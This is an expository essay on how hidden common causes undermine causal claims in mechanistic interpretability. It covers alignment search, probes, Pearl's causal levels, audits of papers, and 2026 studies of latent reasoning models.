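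The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. This suggests that the linear map depends more on what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

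They also tested small networks on hierarchical equality, with vectors of four numbers in place of shapes. The equality variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first two when the maps were linear, but accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers with nonlinear maps. A researcher's conclusion about where the network stores a variable can therefore depend on the kind of map they allow.

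Even with nonlinear maps, accuracy stayed near 50% for one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first vector. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, accuracy on those same examples exceeded 99%. So the low accuracy is probably a result of the map's limited capacity rather than evidence against the algorithm.

### Restricting the map

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses distributed alignment search to study how language models keep track of separate "discourse spaces" in a text. It cites the triviality result and adds several safeguards:

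- The map can select only a linear subspace with perpendicular axes.
- Random subspaces and simpler swaps provide a baseline, and only the accuracy above that baseline counts as evidence.
- One learned subspace should affect what the model reports but not its reasoning, and another should do the reverse.
- A subspace learned on one type of discourse space should also work on others.

The last two safeguards are especially useful because they test predictions that the training did not directly optimise.

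Linearity alone would not be enough, as the running example shows. Let β = 0 and γ = 1, so that X has no effect on Y and Y = K + B. For any number c, define a new variable W = K − cX. Then K = cX + W, and

Y = cX + W + B.

If a researcher swaps X while holding W and B fixed, Y changes by exactly c(X′ − X). The model passes every such swap whether c is 0, 1 or −7, and all of these maps are linear and reversible. In the original units, holding W fixed requires K to change along with X, so this is the same leak as in the earlier section. The route through K can produce any apparent effect of X.

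Requiring perpendicular axes limits the error. If K is the same in the base and source inputs, no single direction can give a larger apparent slope than the 0.5 from the diagonal behind the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe. But this limit depends on how the network scales its units. If the network stored K at a tenth of its size and Y multiplied that value by ten, the apparent slope could be as high as 5.

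A researcher can also run the same analysis on untrained networks, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a simple example using a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier used the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to predict whether each sentence was positive, and its accuracy was better than chance. A trained network should therefore have to beat a random one, not just chance.

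### Testing on new inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs it has not seen. In another experiment with the Mary and John task, Sutter and colleagues trained the alignment map on one set of names and tested it on another. Accuracy on the new names was low. An algorithm that depends only on the order of the names should work for any names, so this is good evidence that the map had memorised details of the training prompts.

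The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. In the main experiments, the maps succeeded on random networks even when the test prompts were not in the training data. New prompts that reuse names from training can therefore leave the failure undetected.

A map could pass even this stricter test if the training and test prompts share a hidden regularity. Suppose every prompt in a study of subject–verb agreement has the form "The keys are" or "The key is". The subject is always the noun nearest the verb, so a variable for the nearest noun would pass the test as well as a variable for the subject, no matter how many new nouns were tried. A prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet" would distinguish the two variables, because its subject is plural and the noun nearest the verb is singular.

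### Two inputs that are always equal

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reduces this problem to five binary variables. X₁ and X₂ are the inputs. X₃ copies X₁, X₄ copies X₂, and the output X₅ copies X₃. So X₁ determines the output and X₂ has no effect on it, but the only allowed inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The proposed explanation is a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, in which each variable copies the one before it. Y₁ corresponds to the irrelevant input X₂, Y₂ to X₃, and Y₃ to X₅. The chain and the network agree on both inputs.

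They also agree after interventions on the middle variable. On the input (0, 0), setting X₃ to 1 makes X₅ = 1 and leaves X₂ = 0. In the high-level variables, this is (0, 1, 1), the same result the chain gives when Y₁ = 0 and the researcher sets Y₂ to 1. The other cases work the same way. Under the post's definition, which covers only interventions on intermediate variables, the chain is a valid abstraction even though it represents the wrong input as the cause.

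The error appears on the input (1, 0), for which the network outputs 1 and the chain predicts 0.

The choice of inputs creates the confounding here. Whatever made X₁ and X₂ equal is their common cause, and the chain omits both that cause and X₁. Its arrow from Y₁ to Y₂ represents only a correlation between X₂ and X₃. Interventions on X₃ cannot expose the mistake, because they cut that arrow. Swapping the whole input doesn't help either, since every permitted source input also has X₁ = X₂. To test the arrow, the researcher has to change X₂ alone, which creates an input outside the permitted set.

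One reply on the forum points out that an abstraction can never guarantee what will happen on new inputs. For any finite set of inputs, one can build a second network that behaves identically on that set and differently on one further input. The author agrees, but thinks it more important that the chain misrepresents the mechanism even on the two permitted inputs. The wrong prediction for (1, 0) only reveals that error.

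Another reply is to restrict the explanation to cases where X₁ = X₂, because an account of typical behaviour can be useful even if it fails in unusual cases. The author accepts that this restriction would make the predictions correct but denies that it would make the chain a good explanation of the mechanism.

Both are right about different uses of the explanation. Someone who needs to predict the output on similar inputs can use the chain with its condition. Someone who wants to change the output by editing one input can't rely on the chain, because it implies that editing X₂ will work, and that edit has no effect. The puzzle seems less serious in practice than the author suggests, since a researcher who suspects the problem can run the network on (1, 0). The harder part is suspecting the problem in a language model, where thousands of properties of a prompt may vary together.

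### A truth subspace that tracked the model's answer

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a study presented at ICML in 2026, found such a mistake in language models. (Its title uses "causal sufficiency" to mean that a component is enough to produce an effect.) The researchers gave three instruction-tuned models arithmetic statements to verify. They used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that seemed to represent whether a statement was true. Intervening on it could correct the models' wrong answers.

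They then trained two probes, classifiers that predict a property from activations. One predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted the model's own answer. On held-out examples, the truth probe did no better than chance, while the answer probe was always right. The researchers concluded that the subspace encodes the model's bias towards an answer rather than arithmetic truth.

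The intervention could not have distinguished between these, because when there are only two possible answers, anything that flips the answer makes every wrong answer right. Truth and the model's answer also have a common cause, the statement. They are much like X₁ and X₂ in the puzzle, except that they differ when the model is wrong.

The probes could separate the model's answer from the truth only because the model made errors. If the model had been right on 90% of the held-out examples, a probe that merely read its answer would have predicted the truth 90% of the time and looked like a good truth detector. A truth probe at chance implies that the model's answers carried almost no information about the truth on those examples. This test is therefore harder to run on a better model. If a model is right 99% of the time, only about one random example in a hundred separates the two variables,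 so researchers would need to look for its mistakes deliberately.

The models verified statements better when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step, and this improvement did not go through the subspace. So the models could reach correct answers without it, which would be surprising if they represented arithmetic truth there.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, which introduced distributed alignment search, contains an earlier sign of this problem. In one of its two tasks, which involved lexical entailment (for example, whether being a dog implies being an animal), the method found a perfect alignment with a variable for the entailment relation. But the researchers could decompose the aligned representation into parts that encoded the identities of the words. Since the words determine whether the relation holds,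 swapping their identities also transfers the relation. The representation of equality in the other task did not decompose this way.

### What more varied inputs can settle

Conflicting explanations do not always cause practical problems. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. It suggests that researchers may not need a unique explanation if their goal is to predict or control behaviour. But most of the explanations in this section make different predictions in cases the researcher hasn't tested.

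More data of the same kind will not help if the explanations differ only on cases that never occur in it. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a lower bound on the resulting error. Suppose two models fit all the data but disagree about a share d of possible interventions. A method that uses only this data must give the same answer whichever model is true, so for at least one of the models, its answer is wrong about at least d/2 of the interventions, however much data it has.

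They illustrate this with images of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink varies with the size of the number. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from labels based on shape 26% of the time. Labels based on colour differ from labels based on shape equally often, so the networks may well have been using the colour.

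Khanzadeh and colleagues propose keeping a list of candidate explanations and repeatedly choosing an intervention for which they predict different results. The researcher discards every candidate that predicts the wrong result, and stops when the remaining ones, possibly several, predict the same results for all permitted interventions within a chosen limit. This took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

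The guarantee holds only if the correct explanation is among the candidates. In some of their networks, information bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, as K carries u past X in the running example. The procedure could then certify a wrong explanation without warning. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates, so random checks are well worth doing, but they don't catch every error.

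More varied inputs can separate two explanations only if some possible input makes their variables differ, as is the case for the equal inputs, the colour and shape of a digit, and arithmetic truth and the model's answer. Two units that copy the same input match on every input, so the researcher can separate them only by overwriting one.

Neither approach can determine the value of c in the equation Y = cX + W + B. Every value describes the same network correctly, but each gives a different meaning to "change X and hold everything else fixed". The researcher has to specify which units stay fixed, and can check whether K changed by reading it after the swap.

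## Which interpretability claims survive a hidden common cause

In the running example, the hidden common cause misleads a researcher who infers from a correlation that X drives Y, but not one who overwrites X. How much a hidden common cause undermines a claim therefore depends on the kind of claim. The table lists six common kinds.

| Claim | What a hidden common cause can do | Evidence that would support the claim |
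|---|---|---|
| A probe or correlation shows that X drives Y | Produce the whole correlation, or cancel the correlation that a real effect would produce | An intervention on X |
| Changing X changes the output on these prompts | Nothing, if the intervention changes only X | Runs of the same prompt with and without the change, and a check that the other variables upstream of the output did not move with X |
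| X acts on Y directly | Nothing, if the researcher holds the variables in between fixed; a false effect, if they only select prompts on which those variables are equal | Overwriting X while holding the other modelled variables fixed |
| This feature represents concept C | Make another property vary with C, so that the feature may represent that property instead | Prompts on which C and the other property differ, and swaps whose effects match C |
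| This circuit is the whole mechanism | Reach the output by a route outside the circuit that the chosen prompts never vary | Prompts that vary widely, and interventions on sets of components outside the circuit; these rule out particular rivals, not all of them |
| The finding will hold on new inputs | Change a correlation, or the size of a real effect, when its own distribution changes | Tests on prompts where the suspected common causes behave differently |

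### What the running example adds to the table

Probes show how easily a common cause can produce a correlation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also ran its film-review classifier on a trained BERT. At every layer, the classifier did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than it did on 100 copies of the network with random weights. The reviewer's opinion is a common cause. It determines the label and shapes the words, which in turn shape the activations of even a random network.

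A network may also hold information it doesn't use. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that predict parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information such probes rely on, BERT's language modelling hardly changed.

Claims about direct effects survive only if the researcher intervenes to hold the intermediate variables fixed, rather than selecting prompts on which they have the same values. Suppose M = X + K and Y = M + K, where X and K are independent and the graph omits K. X affects Y only through M. If the researcher selects prompts on which M equals m, then K = m − X on those prompts, so Y = 2m − X. Y falls by 1 for each unit increase in X, as if X acted on it directly. If the researcher instead overwrites X and holds M at its base value, Y doesn't change.

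A label such as "honesty" depends on the prompts the researcher compared. Joshi and colleagues point out that if honest answers in a dataset are also formal, the data fit both labels equally well. They recommend checking a feature against several sets of contrasting prompts. Even methods with a proof of uniqueness have this problem. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, provably recover those concepts up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't recover them separately.

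New inputs can change a correlation without changing any effect. With β = 0 and γ = 1, X has no effect on Y, and their correlation is v/(v + 1), where v is the variance of u. The correlation is 0.5 in the original data, where v = 1, but it rises to 0.8 if v is 4 and falls to 0.2 if v is 0.25.

Effects measured by intervention can also change between sets of prompts if the network is nonlinear. For example, if Y = KX, raising X by 1 raises Y by an average of 1 on prompts where K averages 1, and lowers Y by an average of 1 on prompts where K averages −1. Each measurement is correct for its own set of prompts but would not hold on the other.

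### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues sort claims like these by computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactual. They illustrate the levels with the earlier example of a model that refuses some requests.

- Association: do the activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses? If so, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it.
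- Intervention: does overwriting those activations change how often the model refuses? If so, they affect refusal on the tested prompts. They may not be the only mechanism, and the change may not work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).
- Counterfactual: given one harmful prompt that the model answered, which change to the activations would have made it refuse? The answer applies to that run, not to other prompts.

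Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. A hidden common cause is the usual reason an association differs from the effect of an intervention, as in the running example.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the initial classifications, and seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims independently. Of 185 usable claims, 99 (53.5%) were worded to imply a higher causal level than the method could support. In 76 of these the gap was one level, typically because the paper described an activation patching result in counterfactual terms. In the other 23, the method supported only an association but the wording was counterfactual, so hidden common causes threaten these claims most.

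This count depends on how one reads a few words. The study classifies "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual, although it acknowledges that authors often use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from". Excusing the 12 claims whose gap rests entirely on such conventions lowers the share to 47%. "The circuit" also seems misclassified, because it implies that the circuit is unique. In another appendix, Joshi and colleagues themselves say that the gap between finding a circuit and finding the only one is not a mismatch of levels.

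### Whether anyone can check a counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a mediation effect in a network is identifiable because the researcher has fully specified both the model and the intervention. A mediation effect is the change in the output when one component takes its value from a source prompt while the input prompt stays the same. A claim about this effect is also a claim about what would have happened in a particular run, so the two papers appear to contradict each other.

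Clinical trials can't check such statements because researchers can't rerun the same patient with a different treatment. Two small networks show why this matters. Let X and b each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, where b depends only on the input, and let Y = b in the first network and Y = Xb in the second. Whether the researcher sets X to 1 or to −1, Y is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half in both networks. An experiment that uses each input only once therefore can't tell the networks apart, even though changing X never changes Y in the first and always changes it in the second. Running a single input twice, once with each value of X, is enough to distinguish them.

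Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: inferring the background factors behind what happened, changing the variable of interest, and working out the result with those factors unchanged. Joshi and colleagues apply this procedure to a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have written if its layer 5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". In their view, activation patching performs only the second step, because it lacks the structural model needed for the other two.

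This seems mistaken for a network's own activations. The background factors are the prompt and any random draws, and the researcher can record both. The structural model is the network itself, so running it with the new activations gives the counterfactual result. Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem when activation patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers. The two always coincide when the researcher patches in a chosen activation on a recorded prompt. Joshi and colleagues also treat the claim that a component was necessary on a given prompt as counterfactual, but the researcher can check it by ablating the component and running the prompt again.

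Their doubts are much more reasonable when the question concerns a concept. Anyone can compute whether the model would have refused if a given direction had the value 3. To compute whether it would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher must first decide which activations constitute recognising harm and which others stay fixed. If the harmful requests in the dataset are also ruder than the harmless ones, a direction learned from them may carry both properties. The researcher could then change the direction, see a refusal, and still not know whether harm or rudeness produced it.

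So the papers mostly concern different quantities. *The Dead Salmons* also argues that a large mediation effect doesn't identify where a mechanism is. Its toy network has two copies of the input, A and B. The effect of swapping either copy is exact, even if the graph omits their shared input. But both copies have the same effects, so the results don't identify either one as the place where the network does the task.

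### What papers disclose about their assumptions

Claims about concepts and mechanisms depend on assumptions that readers need to know. In the two audits mentioned earlier, Lin and Liu found no section devoted to identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports the causal claim.

In the audit of ten papers, one coder recorded evidence from searches of the main texts. Eight papers made only implicit causal claims in their abstracts. Five of the ten supported a causal claim with a validation metric, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, without stating the assumptions needed to link the metric to the claim. Three more did so in part. The two exceptions, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were mainly about how such metrics can fail.

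The sample is too small and selective to show how common the problem is. Even a random sample of ten papers with no such section would be compatible with about a quarter of all papers having one. Some of the coding also looks harsh. Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test or sensitivity analysis in the study of Alpaca by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, but that study ran its search on a randomly initialised network and tried its alignments on changed prompts. These checks bear directly on an assumption Lin and Liu list, that the search finds genuine alignments and not statistical artefacts.

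In the audit of 30 papers, the two coders' agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.56 on the type of causal claim, 0.52 on falsifiability, 0.43 on the misuse of validation metrics, and only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the papers relied on a validation metric in place of assumptions. They argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to code. That may be partly true, but people who read only abstracts could also disagree about papers that state their assumptions clearly in the main text.

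The weakness of the audits matters less for the proposal itself, which Lin and Liu defend on the ground that every causal claim needs assumptions. They ask for five things. For the claim that X affects Y in the running example, a researcher could meet them as follows:

1. **Say whether the claim is causal.** It is: raising X by 1 raises Y by β.
2. **Name the identification strategy.** The researcher swaps X between independently drawn inputs and compares each swapped run with its own base run.
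3. **Number the assumptions and defend them.** The main one is that the swap leaves K unchanged, which is plausible if X is a separate unit.
4. **Test each core assumption, or state what would count against it.** The researcher reads K after each swap.
5. **Explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.** If the swap also moves a fraction λ of K, the estimated effect is β + λγ/2.

The last item is probably the most useful, because it gives readers a number to judge instead of a vague caveat. With γ = 1 and a leak of 30%, the estimate is too high by 0.15, which is minor if β is 2 but makes the estimate useless if β is 0.1.

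Lin and Liu's lists of assumptions for each method don't mention common causes. For a small graph, it would help to name the common causes the graph omits and report which of them the prompts varied. Nobody can list a common cause they haven't thought of, so disclosure makes hidden common causes easier to criticise but doesn't remove them.

### Control without a unique graph

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs any of this. Pragmatic interpretability judges a method by its success on useful tasks. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) recommend proxy tasks on which success would bring researchers closer to their ultimate goal. Lin and Liu consider a similar objection, that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. They reply that their proposal applies only to papers that use causal language.

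The running example supports the pragmatic view up to a point. Suppose someone wants to raise Y and finds a direction that raises both X and K by 1. With β = 0 and γ = 1, this raises Y by 1 on every prompt. They may wrongly credit X, but the control works without a graph. In a real case of the same kind, Marks and colleagues removed gendered features from a classifier, and a balanced test set confirmed the improvement even though the features left part of the activations unexplained.

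The explanation that X causes Y leads to problems when someone relies on it to do something new. Overwriting only X won't change Y. X also predicts high Y less reliably on prompts where the hidden common cause u varies less.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which did poorly when the inputs changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic aim but notes that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no baseline or measure of uncertainty. These objections are good reasons to test a method under the conditions in which people will use it, but they don't justify demanding a unique graph from someone who needs only a reliable control.

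### Two cases from 2026

Latent reasoning models carry out intermediate steps in hidden states, called latent thoughts, instead of writing them down. Earlier studies decoded these thoughts and found apparent mechanisms. In the Coconut model, the thoughts seemed to search a graph by representing several candidate nodes and then narrowing to the ones that lead to the answer. In CODI, they seemed to store intermediate results in arithmetic.

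*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with controls, mainly using GPT-2 small. One control followed Coconut's training curriculum but replaced the thoughts fed back into the model with learned tokens. It showed the same search pattern as Coconut, and intermediate results could be decoded from it more often than from CODI. Another control kept Coconut's feedback but disrupted the curriculum, and its search pattern was reversed.

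The researchers then removed the thoughts at test time and measured accuracy.

| Model | Graph task, with thoughts | Graph task, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disrupted curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Learned tokens, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

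The claim that decoded search steps drive the answer rests on a correlation. The prompt describes the graph, so it influences both the thoughts and the answer and could produce the correlation by itself. The controls show that the search pattern doesn't require feedback, though Coconut could still have used feedback. The removal test is more direct and shows that Coconut can do the graph task almost as well without its thoughts.

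A model might use a backup route when the thoughts are missing, so Aswal and colleagues also patched thoughts from one problem into a run on another problem with a different answer. On the graph task, this did almost nothing to restore the first problem's answer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because thoughts about one graph may be meaningless next to a prompt that describes another. On arithmetic, in both versions of Coconut and in CODI, patching all the thoughts together restored more of the first problem's output than patching the prompt positions did. This result is more convincing because the thoughts had to override a conflicting prompt.

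Aswal and colleagues also amplified the directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive, by factors of up to 100. On the graph task, this changed the answers of Coconut and the model with learned tokens significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that the thoughts have a graded influence even where the model doesn't need them. But a hundredfold increase could easily activate a pathway that ordinary thoughts never use, and they acknowledge that such interventions can take the model outside its normal range.

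The arithmetic results therefore support the claim that changing the thoughts changes the output on these problems, but they don't establish that the thoughts are a scratchpad. Establishing that would require replacing one intermediate number with another and getting the answer that the new number implies.

A July 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, raises similar issues on a larger scale. According to Aswal and colleagues, Gurnee's team uses the Jacobian lens to read activations in terms of a sparse set of directions indexed by vocabulary words, and interprets the resulting space as a global workspace. In cognitive science, a global workspace is a shared store whose contents are available to many separate processes.

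This interpretation combines several claims from the table: that each direction represents the concept its word names, that many later components use it, and, if this is the only such store, that nothing else does the same job. A hidden common cause could make X appear to have wide influence. Suppose ten later units each equal u plus independent noise of variance 1. X then has a correlation of 0.5 with all ten and looks like a hub, although it affects none of them. Supporting the claim would require changing one direction, checking that other routes from the prompt are unchanged, and finding that several different later computations respond as the new word implies.

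Readings from the lens do not always pass such a test. Aswal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bhatia, Blank and Nanda in which the readings suggested that a model was following a particular strategy, but the corresponding directions did not have the causal role that the strategy required. A readable direction is therefore not enough to show what the model uses, although the workspace claim could be true even if some readings are misleading.
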